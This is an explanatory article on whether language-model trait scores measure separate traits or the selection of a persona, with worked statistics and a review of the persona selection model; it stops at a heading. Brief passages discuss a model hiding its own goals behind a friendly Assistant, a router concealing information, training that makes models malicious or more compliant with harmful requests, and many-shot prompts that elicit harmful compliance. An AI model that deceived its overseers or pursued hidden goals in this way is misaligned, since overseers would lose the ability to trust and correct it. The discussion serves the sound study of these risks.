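# Do trait scores in language models measure separate traits or the choice of a character?

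## What is a trait score in a language model, and what is in dispute?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people describe them much as they describe one another, for example as warm or prone to flattery. Researchers turn these descriptions into trait scores, which are numbers for how strongly a model shows a trait such as agreeableness, honesty or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

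Suppose a company instructs its chat model to answer as a salesman who must close the deal today. Before the instruction, the model scored 80 out of 100 for kindness and 85 for honesty. Afterwards, it scores 50 and 45. These scores fit two explanations. The instruction may have lowered two separate dispositions, which another instruction could move in opposite directions. Or it may have changed only the character the model plays, from a helpful assistant to a pushy salesman, who is less kind and less honest.

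### How a model comes by its habits

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts well how documents continue. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or a forum argument but has no settled role.

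In post-training, developers train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces the Assistant, the character that a chat model enacts by default. A character here means a whole pattern of traits, beliefs and manner, which much of the literature calls a "persona".

Anyone with access to the parameters can then change the model again by fine-tuning, which is more training on a narrower set of examples. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) shifted many of the traits they targeted with only 50 sample answers per trait. Prompting takes even less effort because it adds text to the model's input without changing the parameters. This text is often a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's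 first message. The old behaviour returns once the prompt is removed, whereas the effects of fine-tuning last until further training reverses them.

### Three ways to score a trait

The oldest method is the questionnaire. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) asked 18 models to rate statements such as "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). For each statement, they recorded whichever of the five ratings the model made most probable as the next piece of text, rather than having it write an answer. Combining the ratings for all the statements about agreeableness gives an agreeableness score.

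A questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may have little to do with how it acts. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) reported a gap between self-reports and behaviour in *The Personality Illusion*. A second method is therefore to put the model in a situation and rate what it does. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) asked models, for example, what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait being tested, here "evil". People can also rate the answers, but they are slow, and the study covered 53 traits.

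Readers may reasonably question how far to trust a model as judge. Zeng and colleagues used one of the two models they were testing as the judge, so it scored its own answers as well as the other model's. Hunter and colleagues used a model to score 24 traits, then had a second model score 1,200 of the same answers. The two judges agreed closely overall (0.92, where 1 is perfect), but agreement was only 0.69 on the worst trait. Two models can agree because they share a bias, and Hunter and colleagues compared the judge with human raters only in spot checks.

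The third method skips the text and reads the network. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, its internal activity, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, looked for directions in that space that go with traits. For empathy they wrote pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for compassion and close listening, the other for detachment and bare facts. They collected the model's answers under both, averaged the internal activity within each group, and subtracted the cold average from the warm one. The difference is a direction, *b*. The score of any new system prompt is then how far its own activity, *a*, lies along that direction:

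s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. In two dimensions, for example, activity (2, 1) and direction (3, 4) give a score of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. To check the scores, Karny and colleagues wrote prompts asking for each trait at five levels. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, a little over half for sycophancy, and only 34 per cent for hallucination (making things up).

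Their sycophancy direction has "sycophantic" at one end and "honest" at the other, so a model cannot score as both, or as neither, whatever it is really like. Choosing labels this way can fix the relation between two traits before anyone has measured it.

None of the three methods guarantees that the score reflects a trait in the psychologist's sense. In people, a trait is an inner disposition that lasts for years, shows across situations, distinguishes one person from another and helps to cause what they do. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examined six such features and concluded that the questionnaire results of language models fully satisfy none of them, partly because a new prompt changes the answers so easily. This is a reason to treat a trait score as a measurement without assuming what causes it.

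### Scores that move together

A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, from +1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). At a poolside kiosk, for example, ice cream and sunscreen tend to sell well on the same days, so their daily sales over a summer might have a correlation of +0.7. Buying ice cream does not make people buy sunscreen, so something else must cause the correlation.

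The cause could be the temperature, which varies gradually, with sales of both items rising and falling with it. An owner without a thermometer could still estimate something like temperature from the sales. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable, and when it is continuous and explains why several scores move together, they call it a factor. The cause could also be coach parties, if the kiosk sells a lot of everything on days when a coach arrives and very little on other days, with nothing in between. "Coach day" is then a latent class, an unobserved category whose members share a typical profile.

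Both stories produce the same +0.7. To tell them apart, the owner would need more evidence, such as whether the days fall into two clumps or spread out evenly. A character in a language model would be a latent class, like the coach day, while a disposition that can be stronger or weaker on its own looks more like a factor. Statistical software does not settle which is present, because factor analysis is designed to find sliding quantities and can return some even when the cases really fall into a few types.

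### Trait or method?

Two scores may also correlate because they share a measurement method. The standard treatment is *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). It starts from the premise that every test combines a trait with a method, and that separating the two requires measuring several traits by several methods. The table below does this for two traits and two methods, using invented correlations.

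| | Kindness, questionnaire | Honesty, questionnaire | Kindness, rated behaviour | Honesty, rated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kindness, questionnaire** | (.90) | | | |
| **Honesty, questionnaire** | .40 | (.85) | | |
| **Kindness, rated behaviour** | .65 | .20 | (.90) | |
| **Honesty, rated behaviour** | .20 | .60 | .35 | (.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities: how well a measure agrees with itself on a second try. Start with .65 and .60, where the trait is the same and the method differs. These should be well above zero, or the two methods are not measuring a common thing at all. They should also beat the two .20s, where trait and method both differ. Then comes a harder comparison, with .40 and .35, where the traits differ but the method is shared. Here .65 and .60 win again, so the table gives some evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the kindness and honesty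 measures do not merely measure the same thing. The drop from .40 to .20 shows roughly how much of the link between kindness and honesty on the questionnaire came from the questionnaire. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, but that takes at least three traits to check.)

If both .20s were .60, and the .40 and .35 were both .70, the questionnaire score for kindness would predict rated honesty about as well as it predicts rated kindness. The scores would then give no reason to treat kindness and honesty as separate traits.

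Campbell and Fiske reprinted a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. In the classmates' ratings, courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, nearly as high as the reliability of either. But courtesy as rated by classmates correlated only .13 with courtesy on the association test, and honesty only .12 with honesty. The .74 looks largely like a halo effect, in which raters who like someone rate them higher on everything, rather than evidence that polite children are honest. A language model that judges kindness and honesty in the same batch of answers could show the same effect, which would be hard to rule out in a study with a single judge.

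The methods also have to be substantially different. Serapio-García and colleagues found that in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores for the same trait on two personality inventories correlated at .90 on average, which was .48 higher than the correlations between different traits. This is a good result, but both inventories ask the model to rate statements about itself, so Campbell and Fiske would have counted the agreement partly as evidence of reliability. Karny and colleagues used a judge model's ratings to choose the answers that went into their empathy direction, so their internal scores and rated behaviour are not fully independent either.

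The tester partly decides what counts as method and what counts as trait, as Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, their reworking of the scheme. For example, a model's habit of agreeing with any statement gets in the way when a tester is measuring kindness, but it may be what the tester wants to measure when studying sycophancy.

### Correlated across what?

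A correlation requires a population, meaning a set of cases whose scores vary. Each case is usually a person in human studies, but studies of language models can use at least four kinds of case. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often just used different kinds.

The cases can be different models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people and traced most of the differences between models to response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the question.

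The cases can also be different prompts to one model. Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 "respondents" from each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing the question and five ways of presenting the answer options. Many of the self-descriptions are about hobbies and food, so these respondents probably vary less in character than they would if the model were prompted to play both very moral and very dishonest people.

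The cases can also be fine-tuned versions of one model. Hunter and colleagues pooled 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three models, some prompted and some trained, and found that agreeableness and honesty-humility loaded mainly on different factors. Finally, the cases can be repeated runs of the same prompt, which differ only because models choose their words partly at random. Han and colleagues used such runs to see how steady the scores are.

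The same two traits can be positively correlated in one of these populations and negatively correlated in another. Suppose model A plays three characters who score 2, 3 and 4 for kindness and 6, 7 and 8 for honesty, while model B's three characters score 6, 7 and 8 for kindness and 2, 3 and 4 for honesty. Within each model, the kinder character is always more honest. But when the models' average scores are compared, the kinder model is less honest.

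Something close to this happens in practice. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) covers 13 models, each playing many characters. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic. Yet most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than they were by default. Whether agreeableness appears to bring sycophancy with it therefore depends on whether the characters are compared with each other or with the default Assistant.

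### The two views

According to the selection view, prompts and training change trait scores by changing which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this line of thought at length. On this view, kindness and honesty fell together in the salesman case because the new character has less of both.

On the separate-traits view, a model has several dispositions, and each can change without the others changing. On this view, kindness and honesty fell together because the instruction happened to affect both, and a more precise instruction would lower only one.

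Which view is closer to the truth affects how much testers can learn from a safety test. They can't test a model for every bad habit, so they sample a few and hope the results carry over. That hope is reasonable if a model's scores mostly reflect one choice of character, and a sudden drop in honesty is then a warning about many other traits. If the traits are separate, testers can infer little about cruelty from a clean result on deception. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports a case of this kind. Strengthening internal features linked to narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in one of Meta's Llama models produced exploitative behaviour without the deceit one might expect, so the model could have passed a test that checked only for lying.

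A change that looks harmless can also cause trouble. When Hunter and colleagues trained three models to be more cooperative, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84 standard deviations on average, while agreeableness and care for the user fell. Someone who had retested only cooperation would have seen an improvement. Hunter and colleagues advise repeating the safety tests after any fine-tuning, which takes a lot of work. How much of that testing a developer could safely skip depends on how closely the traits change together.

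## Why think that prompts and training choose among whole characters?

The case for the selection view starts with pretraining. A base model learns mostly from text written by people, each with their own beliefs, aims and manner. A model that can tell what sort of person is writing will therefore predict the next words better. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that calls rutabagas sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so to predict what comes next, the model has to infer what else such a person would believe rather than simply repeat what it has read.

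### Working out who is writing

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements (type A), a third believe another set (type B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included (type O). Each article lists ten statements that a single author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31 per cent fitted a type A author, 33 per cent a type B author, and 36 per cent only a type O author. The network had learned to stay with one author for the length of an article, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions.

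The network's internal activity also reflected the author's type. A simple classifier, given the activity after five statements, identified the right type for 98 per cent of new articles. That is close to the best possible result if the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap, because one type O article in sixteen would then open with five statements from the same side by chance. Up to that point, such an article is indistinguishable from one by a type A or type B author. When Andreas set the activity to its average for type A articles, the network wrote as a type A author 89 per cent of the time. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs about its little world, though it can write as someone who does.

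Evidence from real text is harder to interpret. Andreas describes a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that activity up or down controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. Andreas takes this as a sign that the network models what the reviewer intends. But someone who holds the separate-traits view would also expect a single unit to control a single attribute.

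In September 2022, three months before Andreas's paper, a writer using the name janus published a broader version of the idea in an essay called *Simulators*. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, early writers on AI safety had mostly compared three designs: an agent that pursues a goal unprompted, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that a language model is none of these and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern foxes and rabbits alike. A model can likewise write one character who wants to rob a bank and another who wants to stop the robbery, and neither aim belongs to the model.

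Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used this idea to describe chatbots, comparing them to improvising actors who settle into a part as the scene goes on. Suppose someone plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up, and asks what the object was. It answers "a piano". If the player regenerates the answer, it may say "a wardrobe", which fits the earlier replies equally well. Throughout the game there was only a set of possible objects, which shrank as the replies ruled some out. Shanahan and colleagues think of the chatbot's character in the same way, as a set of possible characters that narrows during the conversation. A tester who scores a model early in a conversation may therefore meet different characters on different runs. They confine their argument to base models, which they say have no true voice behind the parts, and leave open whether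 anything inside the network corresponds to a character.

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to truthfulness. They suppose that truthful sources resemble one another in other ways, such as writing formally, so a model can learn to recognise the group, which they call a persona. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On questions about unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 10 per cent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

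On a second set of questions, the gain mostly disappeared. Truthful answers rose from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still cut the figure to 31. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in the first set, and a model could learn that pattern without learning anything about truth.

Their other experiment shows more clearly where such spreading could come from. They invented sources that write equations with four operations, each of which has a right and a wrong meaning. In one version, some sources were mostly right about everything and others mostly wrong. If a new source had been right about three operations, a small network trained on this text continued that source's equations correctly on the fourth, which it had never seen the source use. In the other version, each of the original sources was right about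 only two operations, with little overlap between sources. The network then got the fourth operation wrong for the new source with the best record, because the most similar source in the training text was wrong about it.

Habits spread together when the training text contains a group of sources that share them. This is good evidence for the selection view, but it concerns only one trait, truthfulness, spreading across topics. A single disposition to tell the truth would spread the same way, and Joshi and colleagues did not test whether a more truthful model also became kinder.

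### The idea in numbers

One formula covers all these accounts. Let x be the prompt, y a possible answer and c a character. Then:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

P(c | x) is the weight of character c, or how strongly the prompt x points to it. P(y | x, c) is how likely that character is to give answer y to that prompt. The model's overall probability of giving answer y is the product of these two, summed over all the characters.

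Suppose a shop's chatbot can play only two characters, an Adviser with a weight of 0.8 and a Salesman with a weight of 0.2. The Adviser admits a product's faults 90 per cent of the time and offers an unhappy customer a refund 80 per cent of the time. The Salesman's figures are 20 and 30 per cent. The chatbot as a whole admits faults with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and offers refunds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

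Now add to the prompt an earlier reply, e, in which the chatbot hid a fault. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

P(c | x, e) = P(c | x) · P(e | x, c) / P(e | x)

The denominator, P(e | x), is the sum of the numerators for all the characters. The Adviser hides a fault 10 per cent of the time and the Salesman 80 per cent, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the Adviser and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the Salesman. The Adviser's weight drops from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.24, or one third.

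| | Adviser | Salesman | Chatbot before | Chatbot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight before** | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| **Weight after** | 0.33 | 0.67 | | |
| **Admits faults** | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| **Offers refunds** | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The new evidence was only about honesty, but the figure for refunds also fell, from 0.70 to 0.47, because the weights on the two characters changed while the characters stayed the same. A second hidden fault would reduce the Adviser's weight to about 0.06. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a long prompt full of examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests can get a chat model to agree to another.

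How far refunds fall depends on which other characters are available. Imagining a third character, a Flatterer, shows this. The Flatterer hides faults as often as the Salesman but offers refunds 90 per cent of the time. If it takes half of the Salesman's initial weight, all three characters have a weight of one third after one hidden fault. Honesty falls from 0.76 to 0.43, as before, but refunds fall only from 0.76 to 0.67.

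Training works similarly in this picture, except that its changes to the characters' weights carry over to later conversations. Each training example raises the weight of the characters who would have given that answer to that prompt. The prompt matters because it affects what the answer implies about the character. For example, insecure code is weaker evidence about the writer's morals if somebody asked for it.

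The formula fits base models best. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions at continuing the human side of conversations. The base models gave people's actual words about the same probability as their own output, while the tuned versions gave their own output a much higher probability. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning largely fixes the personality, so it no longer depends much on the prompt. This is a difficulty for the selection view, since most trait scores come from tuned models. But prompts do shift those scores, so some choice of character evidently remains.

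Kang and colleagues also point out that a few stated traits do not identify a single person. A model asked twice to play a shy accountant from Leeds may play a devout one in the first run and an atheist in the second. They don't count this as an error, because the description fits both people. A tester who prompts for one trait is therefore sampling from all the characters who have it.

### What Marks, Lindsey and Olah claim

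The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies this reasoning to chat models. Pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters, including different possible versions of "the Assistant", such as a helpful one, a rude one or a manipulative one. Post-training supplies evidence about which version is right. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance continue to affect which version the model produces. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chat model's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

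Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything a chat model does, or that the model always stays in character. For instance, a model asked to repeat a single word over and over may eventually drift into text that resembles its training data. They also do not deny that post-training teaches new abilities. Nobody in the pretraining text knew the syntax Claude uses to call other software, so Claude must have learned it later. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning something new about the Assistant.

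Some of the evidence comes from behaviour. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A developer is unlikely to have trained for this, but it makes sense if the model draws on human characters to play the Assistant. The example is evidence about where the behaviour came from, but it provides little evidence about whether traits such as kindness and honesty occur together.

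Other evidence comes from the network's internal activity, which researchers can break down into simpler patterns called features. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet becomes active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads a story about a character who faces one. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content is as easy to read from the activity of base models as from that of tuned ones, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result suggests that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but pretraining could just as well have built a separate control for each emotion, which post-training then adjusts one at a time.

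Marks and colleagues themselves caution that features kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will mostly find the inherited ones and overestimate how much a model reuses. Post-training does create new features, though in one comparison they made up less than 1 per cent of the total. They often concern behaviour typical of chat models, such as refusing requests. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way yet to judge how much this new learning matters.

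### Three strengths of the claim

How much the selection view rules out depends on which parts of the formula a prompt or training can change. In the *fixed-stock version*, pretraining leaves behind a finite list of characters with set traits, and prompts and further training only pick one of them. The shop's chatbot could then be only the Adviser or the Salesman, and no amount of further training could produce a Salesman who never lies. None of the writers above goes this far, but this version makes the clearest predictions.

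The *blend version* lets several characters keep some weight, so average scores can fall between theirs. The 0.47 for refunds, for example, matches neither the Adviser nor the Salesman. If those are the only two characters, honesty and kindness still have to rise and fall together. With thousands of characters, including flatterers and brutally frank friends, the right mixture could produce a great many combinations of honesty and kindness, so the view predicts little unless someone can say which characters have most of the weight. Kang and colleagues replace the list of characters with a hidden state of the speaker that can vary continuously. If that state can vary in kindness alone, kindness is effectively a separate factor.

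In the *refinement version*, post-training picks out a character and then alters it, so P(y | x, c) changes as well as P(c | x). A developer could start with the Salesman and train away only the lying. This version is closest to the view of Marks and colleagues, who say that post-training "elicits and refines" the Assistant. In a shorter statement, they place the refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas", where "roughly" could allow for large departures from those personas. They want developers to write stories about AIs that are at ease with being switched off, because so few characters in existing fiction have that trait. They also want others to work out what exactly a persona is.

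Their model therefore doesn't imply that traits are inseparable. A more modest prediction would be that two traits are harder to separate when few characters in the training text have one without the other.

### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Even a perfect description of the Assistant might not fully describe the chat model. Marks and colleagues discuss several accounts of what else could be there. In the most alarming one, which people often draw as a tentacled monster (a "shoggoth") holding a friendly mask, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Trait scores would then describe only the character being played. Kindness and honesty might go together in every test and still not predict how the model would act when behaving differently would serve its hidden goals.

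A milder possibility is a *router*, a simple mechanism that decides which character answers. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to pass such questions to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who can truthfully say they don't know. In the second case, each character would be honest, but the system as a whole would conceal information it had. A router would also make the correlation between two traits depend on the test questions, because different questions would bring out different characters.

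In the least alarming account, the model is a neutral simulation engine, like an operating system, and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. Post-training might still add small extras, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. Such a filter could change one trait score without changing the others, which would look to a tester like evidence for separate traits even though the character had stayed the same.

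Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which the user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, one that the model tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. In their main example, the coin landed on the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and on the other 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave both outcomes about 50 per cent. The user is the one speaking in this text, so the Assistant's preferences apparently affect what the model writes for other speakers too.

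This counts against a perfectly neutral engine. It fits either a hidden agent with the same preferences as the Assistant or an engine that adds a little of the Assistant to everything it writes. In both cases, when a study prompts a chat model to play many characters, the Assistant's traits may show through in all of them.

### Two objections

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts that selection among characters explains a good deal about current systems. On this account, the space of possible characters is constrained, so making a character evil in one respect tends to make it evil in others. Bostock worries about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. To reason well, a model has to avoid repeating itself, compare its attempts and know when to stop, and these skills have little to do with character. Character still affects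 which options the model considers and chooses; for example, a friendly robot on its way to the coffee machine will not kick a baby aside. But enough reinforcement learning could produce an AI far more capable than any person, and the pretraining text contains no real example of how a kind AI with such abilities would behave. The training would have to extrapolate, and Bostock sees no reason for the result to match what people would become if they grew wiser.

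One reader replied that no sudden break need occur, because motives that training has strengthened all along should mostly persist as the model becomes more capable. The reader added that a model that turns nasty once it has power was probably only pretending to be kind from the start. Marks and colleagues take the general worry seriously, noting that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that longer training may make models less like any character. If so, the links between traits that models inherit from human characters should weaken as post-training grows. Researchers could check this by scoring the same model at several stages of post-training.

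The other objection is that the theory explains too much after the fact. Training a model on code with security holes can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which Marks and colleagues attribute to such code being evidence of a malicious author. A critic answered that careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so the theory could have explained a harmless model just as easily. The critic would be more impressed by surprising predictions made in advance. One of the three authors replied that the holes in this code look deliberate, and that the theory predicts only that malice should become more common than it was before training, which it did.

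Knowing which way evidence shifts a model's character is different from knowing how far, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one programmer in a thousand is malicious and leaves a security hole in half of all programs, while the others do so in 5 per cent. Finding one hole makes it about ten times as likely that the programmer is malicious, but raises the probability to only 1 per cent. Finding holes in two more programs raises it to about 50 per cent. But if some programmers are so badly trained that they leave a hole every time, the same evidence favours them instead. Using Bayes' rule to predict how malicious a model should become therefore requires knowing which characters it learned and how common each one is.

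## What does character selection predict about correlations between traits?

According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on one habit also brings out other traits of the characters who have that habit. In one non-moral example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also gave the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues argue that the bird names are evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker, who would also give an outdated number of states.

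An off-target shift occurs when an intervention aimed at one trait changes the score for another. If the selection view is right, the size and direction of these shifts and the correlations between trait scores both depend on which traits occur together among the characters a model can play. A short algebraic derivation gives both the shifts and the correlations.

### Between characters and within them

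Suppose a tester gives a model many prompts and scores every answer for warmth and honesty. The covariance of the two scores measures whether they rise and fall together. The tester calculates it by subtracting the average warmth from each answer's warmth, doing the same for honesty, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two scores' standard deviations gives the correlation.

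Now suppose that each answer comes from a single character, c, and that w_c is the share of answers that come from it. (This is the weight in the earlier mixture formula, averaged over the tester's prompts.) The covariance of any two traits X and Y then splits into two parts:

cov(X, Y) = Σ_c w_c (X_c − X̄)(Y_c − Ȳ) + Σ_c w_c cov(X, Y | c)

X_c and Y_c are the character's average scores, and X̄ and Ȳ are the averages over all the answers. The first term is the between-character part, which is large and positive if the warmer characters are also the more honest ones. The second term is the within-character part, the average covariance among answers from the same character. For example, the same shop assistant might be colder and less frank with rude customers than with polite ones.

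The split is arithmetic and holds however the tester groups the answers. The selection view also claims that most of the covariance lies between characters, and that each character keeps its averages when a prompt or further training changes the characters' weights. Either claim could be false, and someone who holds the separate-traits view can accept the formula and reject both.

### A model with three characters

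As a simple example, suppose a model can play only three characters, each scored from 1 to 5 on warmth, honesty and diligence. The professional scores high on all three. The schemer is cold and dishonest but works hard. The amiable slacker is warm, sometimes bends the truth, and does very little.

| | Weight | Warmth | Honesty | Diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional** | 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
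| **Schemer** | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Amiable slacker** | 0.25 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| **Variance** | | 3.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

Each character always gets the same scores, so the within-character part of the covariance is zero. The professional is 1 point above average for warmth and 1.5 above for honesty, which contributes 0.5 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.75. The schemer is far below average on both and contributes 0.25 × (−3) × (−2.5) = 1.875. The slacker is warmer than average but slightly less honest, and contributes 0.25 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.125. The covariance is therefore 2.5, and the correlation is 2.5 / √(3 × 2.75) = 0.87. The same steps give correlations of −0.33 for warmth and diligence and 0.17 for honesty and diligence.

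This model only selects among three characters and has no separate dispositions, yet its scores for honesty and diligence are almost uncorrelated. The correlation would be exactly zero if the model played all three characters equally often. A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that two traits are separate.

Models do play characters like the schemer. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) gives personality scores for a model playing eight heroes and three villains. The heroes, who include Harry Potter and Nelson Mandela, averaged 4.43 out of 5 for agreeableness, and the villains averaged 1.87. The averages for conscientiousness were much closer, at 4.39 and 4.24, with Hannibal Lecter and Mahatma Gandhi both scoring 4.51.

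### How many factors one choice can produce

The average profiles of K characters can vary in at most K − 1 independent directions, however many traits the tester measures, just as two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane. This means the between-character covariance matrix has rank at most K − 1. The limit is K − 1 rather than K because the characters' weighted deviations from the overall average must sum to zero, so the last character's position follows from the others. A single choice among many characters can therefore produce many factors.

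Blends of three characters can vary in only two independent ways, so a rule must connect the three traits. Here, diligence equals 5 minus twice the gap between warmth and honesty. The professional and the schemer have no gap and score 5, while the slacker has a gap of 2 and scores 1. The average scores of any blend of the three characters follow the same rule. Changing the weights therefore cannot raise honesty without also changing warmth or diligence, even though honesty and diligence hardly correlate.

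Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation. Applied to these scores, it would find two, with 62 and 38 per cent of the variance, and a researcher might well report two separate traits. For the same reason, the selection view could still be correct even though Hunter and colleagues found that agreeableness and honesty-humility load mainly on different factors.

A fourth character can break the rule. If we add a frank curmudgeon, who scores 1 for warmth and 5 for both honesty and diligence, adjusting the weights can raise any one of the three averages alone. This is why the blend version of the selection view rules out so little when there are many characters.

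### When to expect a single general factor

If we remove the slacker from the original cast, the professional has two thirds of the weight and the schemer one third. Warmth and honesty now correlate perfectly, because both are 5 for the professional and 1 for the schemer. Diligence no longer varies, so it can't correlate with any other trait. With two characters, K − 1 is 1, and a single general factor accounts for every trait that varies.

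A larger set of characters can do the same if they can be ranked from good to bad. For example, a saint might score 5 on every trait, a decent neighbour 4, a petty crook 2 and a tyrant 1. These characters differ along only one dimension. Real characters would never line up so neatly, but if they come in the same order on every trait, no two traits can be negatively correlated, and one factor will usually dominate.

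Characters in fiction don't seem to line up this way. Volunteers on a public website have rated 2,000 of them, mostly from films and television, on hundreds of scales such as "uninspiring" to "charismatic". *Ousiometrics* (2021) reports that one axis in these ratings runs from fool to hero and another, at right angles to it, runs from angel to demon, so heroes and demons are not opposites. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026), which uses the same ratings, reports that six dimensions together account for 74.6 per cent of the variance.

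Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found a similar structure inside Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They had the model act out both ends of 385 scales and found a direction for each scale, much as Karny and colleagues did for empathy. An axis of intellectual competence, which includes diligent–lazy, accounted for 37 per cent of the variation among these directions, and an axis of warmth, which includes kind–cruel, for another 22 per cent.

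The selection view predicts one general factor when nearly all the weight shifts between two characters, as might happen when training on insecure code turns a helpful Assistant into a malicious one, but not when a model plays a wide range of characters. One study could therefore find a general factor and another find none, and both results would be consistent with selection. A general factor wouldn't prove selection, since a judge's halo effect can also produce one.

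### Adding variation within characters

So far each character has behaved identically every time. We now restore the slacker and let each character's scores vary from answer to answer, with a variance of 1 for each trait, independently of the other traits. (This example ignores the fact that a real scale stops at 5.) The covariance of warmth and honesty is still 2.5, but their variances rise to 4 and 3.75, so their correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.65. Among the professional's answers alone, the correlation is zero.

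| | Warmth and honesty | Warmth and diligence | Honesty and diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original cast** | 0.87 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| **Same cast, equal weights** | 0.87 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| **No slacker** | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |
| **Original cast, with variation within characters** | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.13 |

Statisticians call the absence of correlation within a class local independence. Models that sort people into classes usually assume it, though *Representing subpopulations with latent profile analysis* explains that researchers sometimes relax the assumption. The selection view doesn't require local independence, because traits can be correlated within a single character. For example, the shop assistant is one person, but becomes both colder and more evasive when customers are rude.

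Psychologists who search for hidden categories of patients already use a looser standard. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, for example, uses a method that requires measures to separate the supposed classes well and to correlate much less within each class than in the full sample. A tester could apply the same standard to characters.

### How far the other traits should shift

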